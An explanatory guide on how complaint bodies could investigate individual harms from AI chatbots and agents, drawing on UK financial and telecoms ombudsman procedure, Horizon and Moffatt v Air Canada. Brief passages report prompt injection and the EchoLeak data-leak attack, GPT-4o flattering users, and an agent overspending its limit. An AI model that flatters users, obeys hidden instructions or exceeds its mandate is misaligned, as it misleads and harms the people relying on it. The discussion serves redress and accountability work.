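# Investigating individual complaints of harm caused by general-purpose AI models

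## What an investigation of an AI complaint has to establish

An AI complaint investigation examines, outside the courts, whether an AI system harmed a particular person and what should follow if it did. Many complaints now concern general-purpose AI models, which companies train for many kinds of task and then build into chatbots and other products. The investigator works for a complaint body, which may be an ombudsman, a human rights commission or a consumer body. Few of these bodies have yet decided a case about a general-purpose model. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) points out that governments have concentrated on preventing AI harms and have given less thought to people already harmed.

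Three invented complaints show the range.

A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot tells him that taking it for a few days will do no harm. On the fifth day he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

A woman with a Nigerian surname asks a letting agency's chatbot about two-bedroom flats and is told that none are available this month. A colleague with an English surname sends the same message an hour later and gets three viewings.

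A couple ask an AI agent to book refundable tickets to Lisbon for under £300. (An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card, as well as producing text.) The agent spends £540 on tickets the airline will not refund.

### Five questions

In each case, the investigator has to find out what happened, which system did it, who is responsible, whether the system's behavior caused the harm, and what would remedy it.

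To find out what happened, an investigator needs the exact text of the exchange. The man remembers a reassurance, but he may have forgotten a warning two lines further down, or he may never have mentioned warfarin in that conversation. For the Lisbon tickets, the investigator also needs to know which pages the agent opened, what it clicked and what the airline's site sent back. The best source for all of this is the activity log, a stored record of the system's inputs and outputs, with times and identifiers.

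The investigator needs to know exactly which version of the model produced the disputed output, because companies change the model underneath a product while keeping the same name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an update to GPT-4o, released by OpenAI on 25 April 2025, that made the model excessively flattering. Anyone who later tested GPT-4o to check a complaint from that week would have needed to know whether they were testing the same version.

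Responsibility usually lies with the provider, the deployer or both. The provider develops a model or product and offers it under its own name, and the deployer uses an AI system in its own service. In the flat-hunting case the letting agency is the deployer, and the fault could lie in its property list, in the instructions it wrote for the chatbot, or in the model it rents from the provider. The contract between the two companies may make one of them liable when the facts suggest the other was at fault. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (UK Parliament Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) concluded that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot a risk or prevent the harm.

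Complaints about agents may involve still more parties. A web page can contain hidden text that diverts an agent from its task, an attack known as prompt injection. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, points out that a trustworthy tool can then do damage because the agent calling it has been diverted. The paper also notes that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a user who was authorized to give it instructions. An investigator looking at the Lisbon booking therefore has to read the couple's own request carefully.

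An investigator who finds an error must still establish whether it caused the harm. The chatbot's advice about ibuprofen was bad, but the man may have swallowed the first tablet before he asked. The flats may have come free in the hour between the two messages. Complaint bodies commonly decide such points on the balance of probabilities, which means they accept a fact if it is more likely than not. This standard doesn't require a full technical explanation. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to trace an incident back through three layers: how developers built and trained the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and the observable slip in its handling of the task (which they call "cognitive errors", without implying a human-like mind). Under this scheme, investigators might trace the Lisbon purchase to software that cut off part of a web page, an airline site that buried its fare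 rules, or an agent that treated "flexible" as meaning "refundable". Engineers need to know which it was to prevent the next mistake, but a complaint body can often uphold the complaint without knowing, provided it can establish what the couple asked for and what the agent bought.

Putting things right is simplest for the couple, who want their money back. The man may want compensation. He may also want the company to stop the chatbot from giving the same answer to somebody else. That request raises the possibility of a systemic issue, a fault likely to have affected many people besides the complainant. The woman may care most about an acknowledgement and a fair chance at a flat, which a payment would not give her.

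### How a chatbot produces a reply

Several pieces of software work in sequence to produce a reply, and a fault in any of them can lead to the sentence the complainant objects to.

When a user sends a message, the software around the model assembles one long text for the model to process. Near the beginning, this text includes the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the provider or deployer gives the model before the user's first message. Users rarely see the system prompt, and small changes to it can have odd effects. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 someone altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to direct its answer on one political topic. Grok then began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other things. Even a complete copy of the conversation from a user who complained about one of those replies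 would not have revealed the cause.

The conversation history comes after the system prompt. A model does not retain earlier messages, so the software normally supplies them again at each turn. An investigator therefore needs the whole conversation to judge a reply, not a screenshot of the last two lines. Twenty messages earlier, the man may have asked for short answers without warnings.

Many products also add stored memory, which is information from outside the current conversation. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. It does not search the user's history for every response or retain every detail. So if the man mentioned warfarin in March, an investigator cannot assume the word was in the text the model processed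 in June. ChatGPT may also use the name on the user's account where that seems relevant, so a name suggesting a person's ethnicity can reach the model even if the person never typed it into the chat.

The model then processes the assembled text. It is essentially a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that is used to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one token, usually partly at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Suppose that at the decisive point in the ibuprofen answer, the model gives a probability of 97 per cent to a word that begins a warning and 3 per cent to one that begins a reassurance. About three users in a hundred will get the reassurance, and the rest of the reply will tend to be reassuring too, because each new token becomes part of the text used to predict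 the next one.

A setting called temperature controls how likely a model is to choose less probable tokens. *The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, illustrates this with a request for an unconventional cat name. Three attempts at a low temperature all gave versions of "Sir Whiskerflame von Purrington", while a medium temperature also produced "Sir Whiskerflame of the Midnight Snack". *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that commercial models can still give different answers to the same question at a temperature of zero. In theory they should not, because the software then always takes the most likely token.

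A single test is weak evidence for either side of a complaint. A provider that enters the man's question once, gets a sensible warning and submits the screenshot has shown very little. Nor can the woman prove discrimination with one pair of answers, since two messages under the *same* surname might also have produced different replies. Investigators can instead use replay, which means running the recorded conversation many times to see how often the disputed response recurs.

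Safety filters work alongside the model. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes in *Our Approach to User Safety* how separate detection models flag harmful content and how filters may then block a reply. It may also temporarily make detection more sensitive for users who have repeatedly broken its rules, which is another reason two people who send identical words can be treated differently. Anthropic concedes that the filters can block harmless answers and let harmful ones through.

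Some models produce a reasoning trace before they answer, which is intermediate text that looks like working-out. It can help an investigator see, for instance, that an agent had picked up the wrong price limit. But it may not reflect what produced the answer, so it is safer to treat it as a lead than as proof. An agent goes through the whole sequence repeatedly. The model's output calls a tool, the tool's result is added to the text, and the model runs again. The Lisbon agent may have done this dozens of times before it paid, and an error could have occurred at each pass.

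### Complaint bodies and their neighbours

An ombudsman scheme is a free, independent service that investigates complaints against firms or public bodies and then decides or recommends an outcome. It works mostly through letters, records and questions, and the complainant doesn't need a lawyer. A human rights commission handles complaints about discrimination and other rights; here the term includes European equality bodies. Consumer bodies deal with goods and services that people have bought, and many try to broker a settlement before anyone makes a decision. The woman looking for a flat would most naturally go to a commission and the couple to a consumer body. It is less obvious where the man should go, because no long-established ombudsman was set up to handle complaints about health advice from chatbots.

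Courts decide legal liability. A judge can order a company to pay damages, and in common-law countries the ruling guides later cases. A complaint body has only the powers its founding rules give it, but these may let it consider what is fair as well as what is lawful. There is still little law on AI harm, though that need not stop a claim. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises a legal statement on unintended harm by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an initiative backed by the Ministry of Justice. The taskforce considers English common law flexible enough to deal with such harm, with judges extending existing doctrines step by step. That may well be right, but for somebody who has lost £540, finding out would cost more than the loss.

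Regulators enforce rules across a whole market. They can investigate, fine and prohibit, and an individual's complaint may prompt them to act, but they are mainly concerned with the company's conduct rather than what it owes to one person. In each EU country, a market surveillance authority enforces the AI Act against AI systems, and people may complain to it about breaches. Britain has no equivalent. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported in February 2026 that at least 13 UK regulators had some AI remit, but none was dedicated to AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the gaps between these regulators leave some people with no redress, and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The campaign group Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline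 to respond has passed without any commitments.

Incident databases collect reports so that others can learn from them. Members of the public can send reports to some of these databases, but nobody adjudicates them. The best known is the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed it as it stood in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents drawn from 4,743 reports, mainly from news and trade media. An entry needs only a plausible argument that harm occurred, and the database has no investigators like those who produce aviation's accident records. Only 48 incidents had a report that the editors had tagged as a response, such as an acknowledgement from the company involved. Richards and colleagues also saw tentative signs that organisations got more substantial responses than individual users did.

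Governments could run a more formal reporting system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI, modeled on the systems for vaccines and aircraft, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. This would also inform regulators and industry without settling individual cases. Several similar reports would give a complaint body good reason to suspect a systemic issue, but they would be poor evidence of what a chatbot told one man about ibuprofen.

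### Who holds the evidence

The complainant has a partial copy of the exchange, and the company holds nearly everything else. This imbalance causes most of the practical problems in these investigations.

Even a careful complainant's copy of a conversation lacks some of the text the model was given. ChatGPT may list the "sources" that personalised a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor, and a shared link to the conversation omits the memory sources. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT has also created memories from chat history in the background, in addition to the saved memories that a user could inspect. Anthropic publishes a core system prompt for its current models, but Anthropic's *System prompts* states that this is one version, used for some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. Claude's memory also changed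 from a daily summary to a set of separate entries on 10 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), so a test in August would not assemble the model's text in the same way as a chat in June.

The company, by contrast, can usually look up the activity log, the model version, the system prompt in force that day and the record of recent changes. Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to show why these records matter. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by emailing hidden instructions. Researchers reported it, Microsoft fixed it, and public advisories described it. Outsiders still could not determine exactly how and why the system had complied, because Microsoft had not released the necessary logs, reasoning traces and design documents. A private individual with a screenshot has much less evidence than those researchers had.

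The imbalance has limits. The couple know what permissions they gave the agent, and the man can obtain his hospital notes. The company may hold every record and still be unable to explain the behaviour. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the sycophancy.

A delayed complaint is also harder to prove. Companies delete records after a set time, called the retention period, so a man who spends two months recovering from a stomach bleed may complain after the log has been deleted.

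## How financial and telecoms ombudsmen investigate

Banks and phone companies hold nearly all the records when a customer disputes a charge, much as AI companies do when a user disputes an answer. Ombudsmen have been settling disputes between customers and banks or phone companies for decades. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against banks, insurers, lenders and other financial businesses, opened about 25 years ago. Its procedures cover cases where a firm fails to hand over a record, and cases where the firm's computer records contradict what the customer remembers.

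In an invented example, a retired teacher in Leeds finds three cash withdrawals on her bank statement, totalling £900, from a machine two miles from her house. Her card is in her purse, and she says nobody else knows the PIN. The bank refuses a refund, saying its records show that her card and the correct PIN were used.

### The bank answers first

The teacher has to complain to the bank before the ombudsman will investigate. *DISP 3 Complaint handling procedures of the Financial Ombudsman Service*, a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, normally gives a firm eight weeks to respond. The limit for complaints about payments is usually 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional circumstances. If she goes to the ombudsman too early, it sends her complaint back to the bank.

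Once she has the bank's final response, she usually has six months to take the complaint further. She must also complain within six years of the withdrawals or, if later, within three years of when she should have realised she had grounds to complain.

This first stage produces evidence as well as settlements, because the bank has to look up the withdrawals while the records are fresh and commit to an explanation. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Our process* tells firms to supply their final response and an outline of their current position in every case, so an investigator can see whether the explanation has changed. The bank can make a new offer within 14 days of hearing that the case has moved to investigation. If the customer accepts, the ombudsman may leave the case out of its published count of outcomes that changed in the consumer's favour, which gives the bank a reputational reason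 to settle.

The ombudsman also checks whether it has the power to consider the complaint, and hears from both sides if the bank says it does not. It can dismiss some complaints without considering their merits, and the grounds for doing this expanded on 1 October 2026. They now include abusive behaviour by the complainant, disputes that another body is already handling, and cases better suited to a court. The ombudsman can also dismiss a complaint for other compelling reasons. One of the FCA's examples is a complaint that clearly has no reasonable prospect of success, though deciding this comes close to judging the merits.

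Consumer groups worried that these powers would shut out legitimate complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service replied in its policy statement, *Modernising the Redress System* (2026), that it uses dismissal sparingly. It dismissed just over 1,000 of the more than 225,000 complaints it resolved in 2024/25. Those figures predate the wider grounds for dismissal, so the report it has promised on their first year will be better evidence.

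Incomplete files are a much more common problem. When important information arrives late, the first assessment takes over three weeks longer on average, and in about 500 cases a year staff ask for more information at least ten times. The ombudsman therefore plans to add a registration stage, in which staff will check that a case is ready before an investigator begins work. It chose fraud and scam complaints for a pilot starting in October 2026. However, about a quarter of respondents to a YouGov survey said that being asked for more information at the start might make them less likely to pursue a complaint.

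### From investigator to ombudsman

An investigator takes the teacher's case first and asks both sides for evidence, usually within two weeks. Hearings are rare. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *How we resolve complaints* explains that either side can describe what they remember, and that missing paperwork does not automatically decide a case. The teacher can say where she was that evening and who had been in her house, and the bank can send its transaction log.

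The FCA's rules let the ombudsman consider evidence that a court would exclude, or do the reverse. It can consult regulators and outside experts. It can also require either party to produce evidence, and a court can deal with a refusal. In a dispute over £900, it is probably more useful that the ombudsman has a simpler sanction, which is to decide the case on the evidence it has and take account of a party's failure to supply the rest. A bank that cannot produce its log therefore risks losing for that reason. Similarly, the ombudsman can close the teacher's case if she ignores a request.

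Some of the bank's evidence may be too sensitive to share. The ombudsman can accept information in confidence and give the other party only a summary or an edited version, and the FCA specifically mentions security information. A bank could then explain how its fraud checks work without helping fraudsters evade them, but the teacher may have to answer a technical argument she has not seen in full.

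The investigator then sends both sides an assessment with reasons and a recommendation. Most cases end at this stage. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman reviews the whole case afresh, including any new evidence. An ombudsman who is leaning towards a different result usually issues a provisional decision, so that both sides can respond before it becomes final.

By law, the ombudsman decides a complaint according to what they consider "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". They must take into account the law, regulators' rules and guidance, codes of practice and, where appropriate, good industry practice. Because the ombudsman only has to weigh these, the decision may differ from a court's. Since October 2026 the rule has stated expressly that the relevant standards are those in force when the firm acted, so a bank cannot lose a case merely because it later bought a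 better fraud detector.

The final decision binds the teacher and the bank only if she accepts it by the date the ombudsman sets. If she accepts, she is unlikely to be able to sue for more. If she rejects it or does not reply, neither side normally has to do anything, and she may still be able to go to court. The bank cannot reject the decision or withdraw. Neither side can appeal simply because it dislikes the result, but either can seek judicial review, in which a judge usually examines whether the decision was rational and the process fair.

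If the teacher wins, the ombudsman will aim to put her in the position she would have been in without the bank's mistake, which here means £900 and perhaps interest. Since April 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service has been able to award up to £455,000 over a firm's conduct on or after 1 April 2019, and up to £205,000 over earlier conduct. An award can also cover distress or inconvenience, and the ombudsman can direct a firm to take a particular step.

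How long this takes depends heavily on the records. The ombudsman aims to answer within 90 days of receiving a complete file. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) reported that it closed 51 per cent of cases within three months of starting an investigation in April to June 2026, up from 46 per cent a year earlier.

### Who pays, and what Parliament may change

The teacher pays nothing, because financial businesses fund the scheme through a general levy and a fee for each case. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) set the compulsory levy at £86 million for 2026/27 and the case fee at £680. A firm owes the fee even if it wins, but pays only £500 if it wins against a complaint brought by a professional representative. Each firm also has an annual allowance of £2,000, which covers two cases and most of a third.

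A bank facing a £900 claim therefore has a financial reason to settle, even if it thinks the customer is wrong. This helps people with small claims but could also reward weak claims. Since April 2025, the ombudsman has also charged claims companies and other professional representatives, currently £80 if the consumer wins and £260 if the firm does. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026), professional representatives brought 18 per cent of cases that year, down from 50 per cent the year before. The charges were probably not the only cause, since complaints about motor finance commission also fell sharply.

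Even an informal investigation is expensive. The Financial Ombudsman Service's average cost per case was £1,174 in 2025/26, and it had about 2,500 full-time-equivalent employees, plus contractors. Its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* (2026) reports 214,600 new complaints, down from 305,700 the year before. The ombudsman upheld 30 per cent of complaints. Demand is hard to predict. The ombudsman budgeted for 199,000 new complaints in 2026/27, but Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026) reports a much higher forecast for the following year.

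The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), which had passed the Lords and was before the Commons in late November 2026, would make larger changes. According to a Financial Ombudsman Service factsheet, the Bill would set a ten-year limit for bringing complaints, with exceptions. It would also tie the fair and reasonable test more closely to the FCA's rules, and require the ombudsman to ask for the FCA's view where those rules are ambiguous.

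Firms want decisions they can predict from the rulebook, but a firm could follow every rule and still treat a customer badly. During the Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, Lord Sikka objected that the Bill would favour firms that had "ticked the right boxes". His objection would be especially strong for a new technology, because regulators tend to write detailed rules after the first complaints have arrived.

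### Disputes with phone companies

Australia's Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman (TIO) places more emphasis on getting the two sides to agree. Phone and internet companies must join the scheme by law, and they fund it. A customer complains to the company first. If that fails, the customer can go to the TIO, which refers the complaint back to the company and usually gives it ten business days to reach an agreement. If the two sides still disagree, TIO staff attempt conciliation by collecting information from both and trying to broker a settlement. If conciliation fails, the ombudsman can make a decision worth up to A$100,000, which binds the company if the customer accepts it.

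Few complaints to Australian phone companies reach the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman (TIO). According to ACMA, the communications regulator, the escalation rate fell from 7.2 to 6.6 per cent in April to June 2026. Companies took an average of 4.7 days to resolve a complaint. A low escalation rate is only partly reassuring, because some customers give up.

The TIO still has a large caseload for a country of Australia's size. It received 57,592 complaints in 2024-25, 89 per cent from households and the rest from small businesses (Johnson, 2025, *Still too many struggling with mobile phone services, bills*). It received another 14,002 in January to March 2026, when 32.7 per cent more complaints sought compensation for financial loss than in the previous quarter (Wangaratta Chronicle, 2026).

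The TIO can also investigate systemic issues. If fifty people report the same unexplained charge, the billing software may be at fault, and refunding each person would not fix it. The TIO can ask the company to correct the fault for everyone and can refer the matter to ACMA if the company refuses.

In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, approves two independent schemes for telecoms complaints, the Communications Ombudsman and CISAS. Every provider that serves households or small businesses must belong to one. As in finance, a decision binds the provider if the customer accepts it. Customers have had to wait eight weeks before using a scheme, and in 2025 Ofcom moved to shorten this to six. Providers choose which scheme to join, which gives the schemes a reason to keep them happy. Ofcom's approval and monitoring are the main protection against this. Ofcom also handles enforcement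 when a provider's fault affects the wider market.

### What a computer record proves

The bank's log is the most important evidence in the teacher's case, but the law limits what the bank can conclude from it. When a customer denies authorising a payment, regulation 75 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in its accounts. The bank must also prove that no technical breakdown or other deficiency in its service affected the payment. Authentication means checking the customer's identity or the validity of the card's use, for example by reading the chip and verifying the PIN.

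Under the same regulation, a record that somebody used the card is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to show that the teacher authorised the payment, or that she was fraudulent or grossly negligent, even if the bank proves all that. If the bank accuses her of fraud or gross negligence, it has to provide supporting evidence.

So the investigator looks for ways that the log could be accurate and the teacher truthful. Somebody might have watched her enter the PIN at a supermarket, taken the card that afternoon and returned it before she noticed. The investigator would ask who had been in the house and when the teacher last used the card. A thief would normally take as much as possible before the bank blocked the card, so if the log showed three modest withdrawals over several days, that would suggest somebody who was not worried about being caught.

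If nobody else could have taken the card or learned the PIN, the ombudsman may decide that the teacher probably made the withdrawals herself or let somebody else make them. That decision could be wrong. The word "necessarily" allows the log to be enough in some cases, and an honest customer may not know how a thief got her PIN.

A court faced a similar dispute in *Job v Halifax* (2009). Alain Job denied making eight cash-machine withdrawals worth £2,100. The bank relied on computer records indicating that the machine had read the card's chip and accepted the correct PIN. The county court judge in Nottingham accepted that the withdrawals were probably made with Job's own card and PIN, and found for the bank. The decision depended on how far the judge trusted records that Job had little means of testing.

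In many fraud complaints, by contrast, nobody disputes the log. MoneyAge's *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025* (2026) reports that about 20,000 of the fraud and scam complaints in 2025 came from people who had authorised the payment. Banks treat these payments as authorised even if a criminal deceived the customer, so the dispute is about whether the bank should have spotted the scam. A payment made by an AI agent could be harder to classify, because the user authorised the agent but perhaps not the purchase.

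Phone records leave a similar gap. Suppose a man from Melbourne comes home from Bali to a A$1,900 bill for mobile data and insists he had roaming turned off. The network's records show when his SIM card connected to an Indonesian network and how much data it transferred, but not whether he was watching films or his phone was updating itself.

An investigator could check the bill against the Indonesian network's own records, which are useful because a different company made them. If the two match, the usage probably happened. The investigator would also need his phone company's record of the texts it sent the man when he landed, to see whether they gave him fair warning of the price. If they didn't, he could get most of his money back even if the usage was real.

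### When courts trusted the computer

The Post Office Horizon scandal shows the danger of investigators accepting a computer record too readily. Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for Post Office branches. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters in cases involving Horizon evidence.

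Some cases were civil disputes over debts. In 2007 the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, to pay about £26,000 for apparent shortfalls. The judge treated the signed branch accounts as binding unless Castleton could show they were wrong. He had no lawyer, and the information that might have helped him was in a system run by the other side's supplier. The costs of the case, more than £300,000, bankrupted him.

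The High Court took a very different view in 2019, after more than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu's records of known errors and evidence from its technical staff helped to show this, which no individual branch's figures could have done. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. An Act of Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions in 2024.

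The law of evidence had made these cases harder to defend. Until 2000, criminal prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, partly because it had become burdensome as computers spread. Courts then applied a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, so a defendant had to find some sign of a fault before the prosecution had to prove there was none. The presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it.

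Regulation 75 takes the opposite position and requires the bank to rule out a technical fault, even if the customer cannot suggest one. How well this protects the customer depends on how hard the investigator presses the bank for evidence. A bank's statement that its systems were working normally is much weaker evidence than its list of known faults for the week of the disputed payment. An investigator who had asked the Post Office for Horizon's error records, and for a list of everyone able to alter a branch's accounts, would have been close to the truth years earlier.

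### Applying the procedure to AI

Much of this would transfer to AI complaints. If a provider had to answer first and within a fixed time, it would have to look for the log early, perhaps before the retention period ended. A case fee would encourage it to settle small claims, because £680 is more than the couple's agent spent on the tickets to Lisbon. If a provider failed to supply a conversation it still held, the complaint body could take that into account and decide the case anyway. It would be harder to know what to infer if the provider had deleted the log on schedule before anyone complained.

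The financial ombudsman's rule on test cases could also be useful while AI law is unsettled. If a complaint raises an important or novel legal point, the firm can ask the ombudsman to let a court decide it. The firm must first undertake to pay the complainant's reasonable costs, including the costs of any appeal the firm brings. This could produce a precedent on chatbot advice without making the complainant pay for the case.

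Regulation 75 covers only payments, but legislators could write a similar rule for chatbots and agents. The provider would have to show which model version produced the reply, that the log was complete, and that no known fault was affecting the service. The last requirement is especially important after Horizon. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users affected many conversations, but a user who read only one could easily have thought the replies were ordinary.

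A much bigger obstacle is that AI providers seldom belong to a scheme like the financial ombudsman's, which has power over banks because the law makes them part of it. Even when a bank's own chatbot gives the bad advice, the ombudsman can require evidence only from the parties to the complaint, and the company that supplied the model may not be one. The ombudsman could ask that company for help, but would otherwise depend on whatever the bank had kept or could obtain under its contract with the supplier.

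Governments can pass laws that require large technology companies to join an ombudsman scheme. *Complaints about online platforms often go nowhere* (Tan, 2026) describes an Australian scheme that requires banks, phone companies and global digital platforms to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority's dispute service by 1 September 2026. The scheme covers only scams, and the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman still can't handle complaints about other problems with online platforms.

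The ombudsman model may fit the harm itself less well. Putting people back where they would have been works for a known loss such as the teacher's £900, but not for a stomach bleed or a flat the woman might not have got anyway.

An AI complaint also lacks a record like the account balance, which shows the loss. The teacher and her bank agree that £900 left the account, but disagree about who took it. In the ibuprofen case, both sides might accept the provider's log as accurate, but the log would not show that the answer was wrong. Someone with medical knowledge would have to say what a safe answer would have been, given what the man had told the chatbot. The letting agency's log might show even less sign of a problem, because a message saying that no flats are available is suspicious only when compared with the replies other people received.

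## Deciding which body can act and against whom

A complaint body that has no power over the company responsible has to turn away even a strong complaint. If two people get the same wrong answer from the same model, one may get a free investigation because they were using a bank's app, while the other has to sue.

To find out whether any body can act on a complaint, an investigator can first list the companies behind the AI system, then identify the legal wrong, and then look for a body with power over one of those companies for that kind of wrong. People who start with the body tend to complain about whichever company it covers, and that company may have done nothing wrong.

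### Listing the companies

Up to three companies may be involved in providing a chatbot. The model provider trains the model. The app maker builds a product on that model, such as a customer-service assistant. The deployer offers the product to its own customers. The letting agency's chatbot could easily involve all three. When somebody opens ChatGPT on their own phone, OpenAI is both model provider and app maker, and there is no deployer.

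Complainants usually know only the name shown on the screen. The terms of service identify the company that contracts with the user, which may be a foreign subsidiary, and a card statement shows who charged the user. A deployer can tell the investigator who supplies its software. Asking the chatbot is less reliable because models sometimes name the wrong developer.

The list should also include companies that had nothing to do with the AI. For the Lisbon tickets, these are the airline and the bank that issued the couple's card. The couple could complain to the bank that they never authorised a £540 payment. The Financial Ombudsman Service could decide that point even though it has no power over the company that made the agent. The couple might well lose, because they gave the agent their card.

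### Naming the wrong

People complain that a chatbot lied to them or ruined their holiday. The investigator has to restate the complaint as a wrong that at least one body has the power to deal with. Five types of wrong cover most cases.

*Bad service* includes an agent that ignores a price limit, or a subscription that the customer cannot cancel. A *misleading statement* is a false or incomplete claim that leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. *Discrimination* is worse treatment connected with a characteristic the law protects, such as race or disability. The warfarin case seems to involve an *unsafe product*, though lawyers might also plead it as negligent advice.

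People who were never customers can still complain about *misuse of personal data*. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells strangers that a dentist in Lyon lost her licence for fraud. She has no contract with the provider and cannot complain as a consumer, but data protection law gives her a right to have inaccurate information about her corrected, and she can assert that right directly against the provider.

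One event can involve several wrongs. The agency told the woman looking for a flat that there were none when there were some, so she could complain of discrimination or of bad service. The bad-service complaint is easier to prove and may go to a body that decides faster, but a finding that the agency was careless might not give her the acknowledgement she wants.

### Matching them to a body

The investigator then checks whether the body covers this company, this kind of complaint, this complainant and the place where the events happened. The usual starting points are:

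| Wrong | EU | UK | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad service or misleading statement | Consumer dispute body, if the company takes part | Sector ombudsman where one exists; otherwise small claims | Sector ombudsman where one exists; otherwise state consumer agency or tribunal | State attorney general or consumer office; small claims |
| Discrimination | National equality body | Court or employment tribunal | Human rights or anti-discrimination commission | Federal housing or employment agency; state civil rights agency |
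| Misuse of personal data | Data protection authority | Data protection regulator | Information commissioner | State authorities, where state law applies |
| Unsafe product | Market surveillance authority or AI Office, for breaches of the AI Act; court for compensation | Product regulator; court for compensation | Product regulator; court for compensation | Product regulator, if the product is within its remit; court for compensation |

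Two invented cases show how much depends on the company. A nurse in Cardiff has £20,000 in a one-year savings account and needs it early to repair her roof. She asks the chatbot in her bank's app whether she will lose any interest if she withdraws the money. The chatbot says no, and the bank then deducts about £420.

The Financial Ombudsman Service can take the nurse's case because she is a consumer, the bank is a member of the scheme, and the complaint is about an account the bank runs. The bank is accountable for the information she got from its app, even if it rented the model from a company in California. Whether it can recover the £420 from its supplier depends on their contract and need not delay her case.

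Her neighbour, who has the same account, asks a general chatbot on his phone the same question, gets the same answer and loses the same amount. The ombudsman can't consider a complaint against the chatbot's provider, because it is not a financial business. Even if the chatbot had given regulated investment advice, a provider without authorisation would normally be outside the scheme. The ombudsman could consider a complaint against the bank, but the neighbour would probably lose, since the bank gave him accurate terms and had nothing to do with the chatbot. He can write to the provider and, if that fails, bring a small claim, but the provider will probably rely on terms of service that warned him to check important answers.

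Some products fall between these two cases. A budgeting app that reads customers' bank accounts normally needs the Financial Conduct Authority's permission to do so, and the ombudsman can then consider complaints against its maker about that service. An investigator should therefore search the regulator's register before telling someone that no body can consider their complaint.

### Air Canada's chatbot

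The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, mostly without a hearing. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. An employee later admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

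Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, when it was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". A company is responsible for everything on its website, whether a customer reads it on a fixed page or in a chat window.

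Rivers then applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The chatbot's statement was inaccurate, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada's best argument was that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should check one against the other.

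The airline also lost two points by failing to produce documents. It relied on a term in its tariff, the contract for carriage, but did not supply it. Moffatt's only evidence of the bereavement fare was a phone call in which an employee said it was about C$380 each way. Rivers accepted that figure because Air Canada was best placed to know the true fare and had not provided a different one.

He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and the tribunal's fee brought the total to C$812.02. (The damages should have been C$20 higher, because two of the sums in the decision are each C$10 out.)

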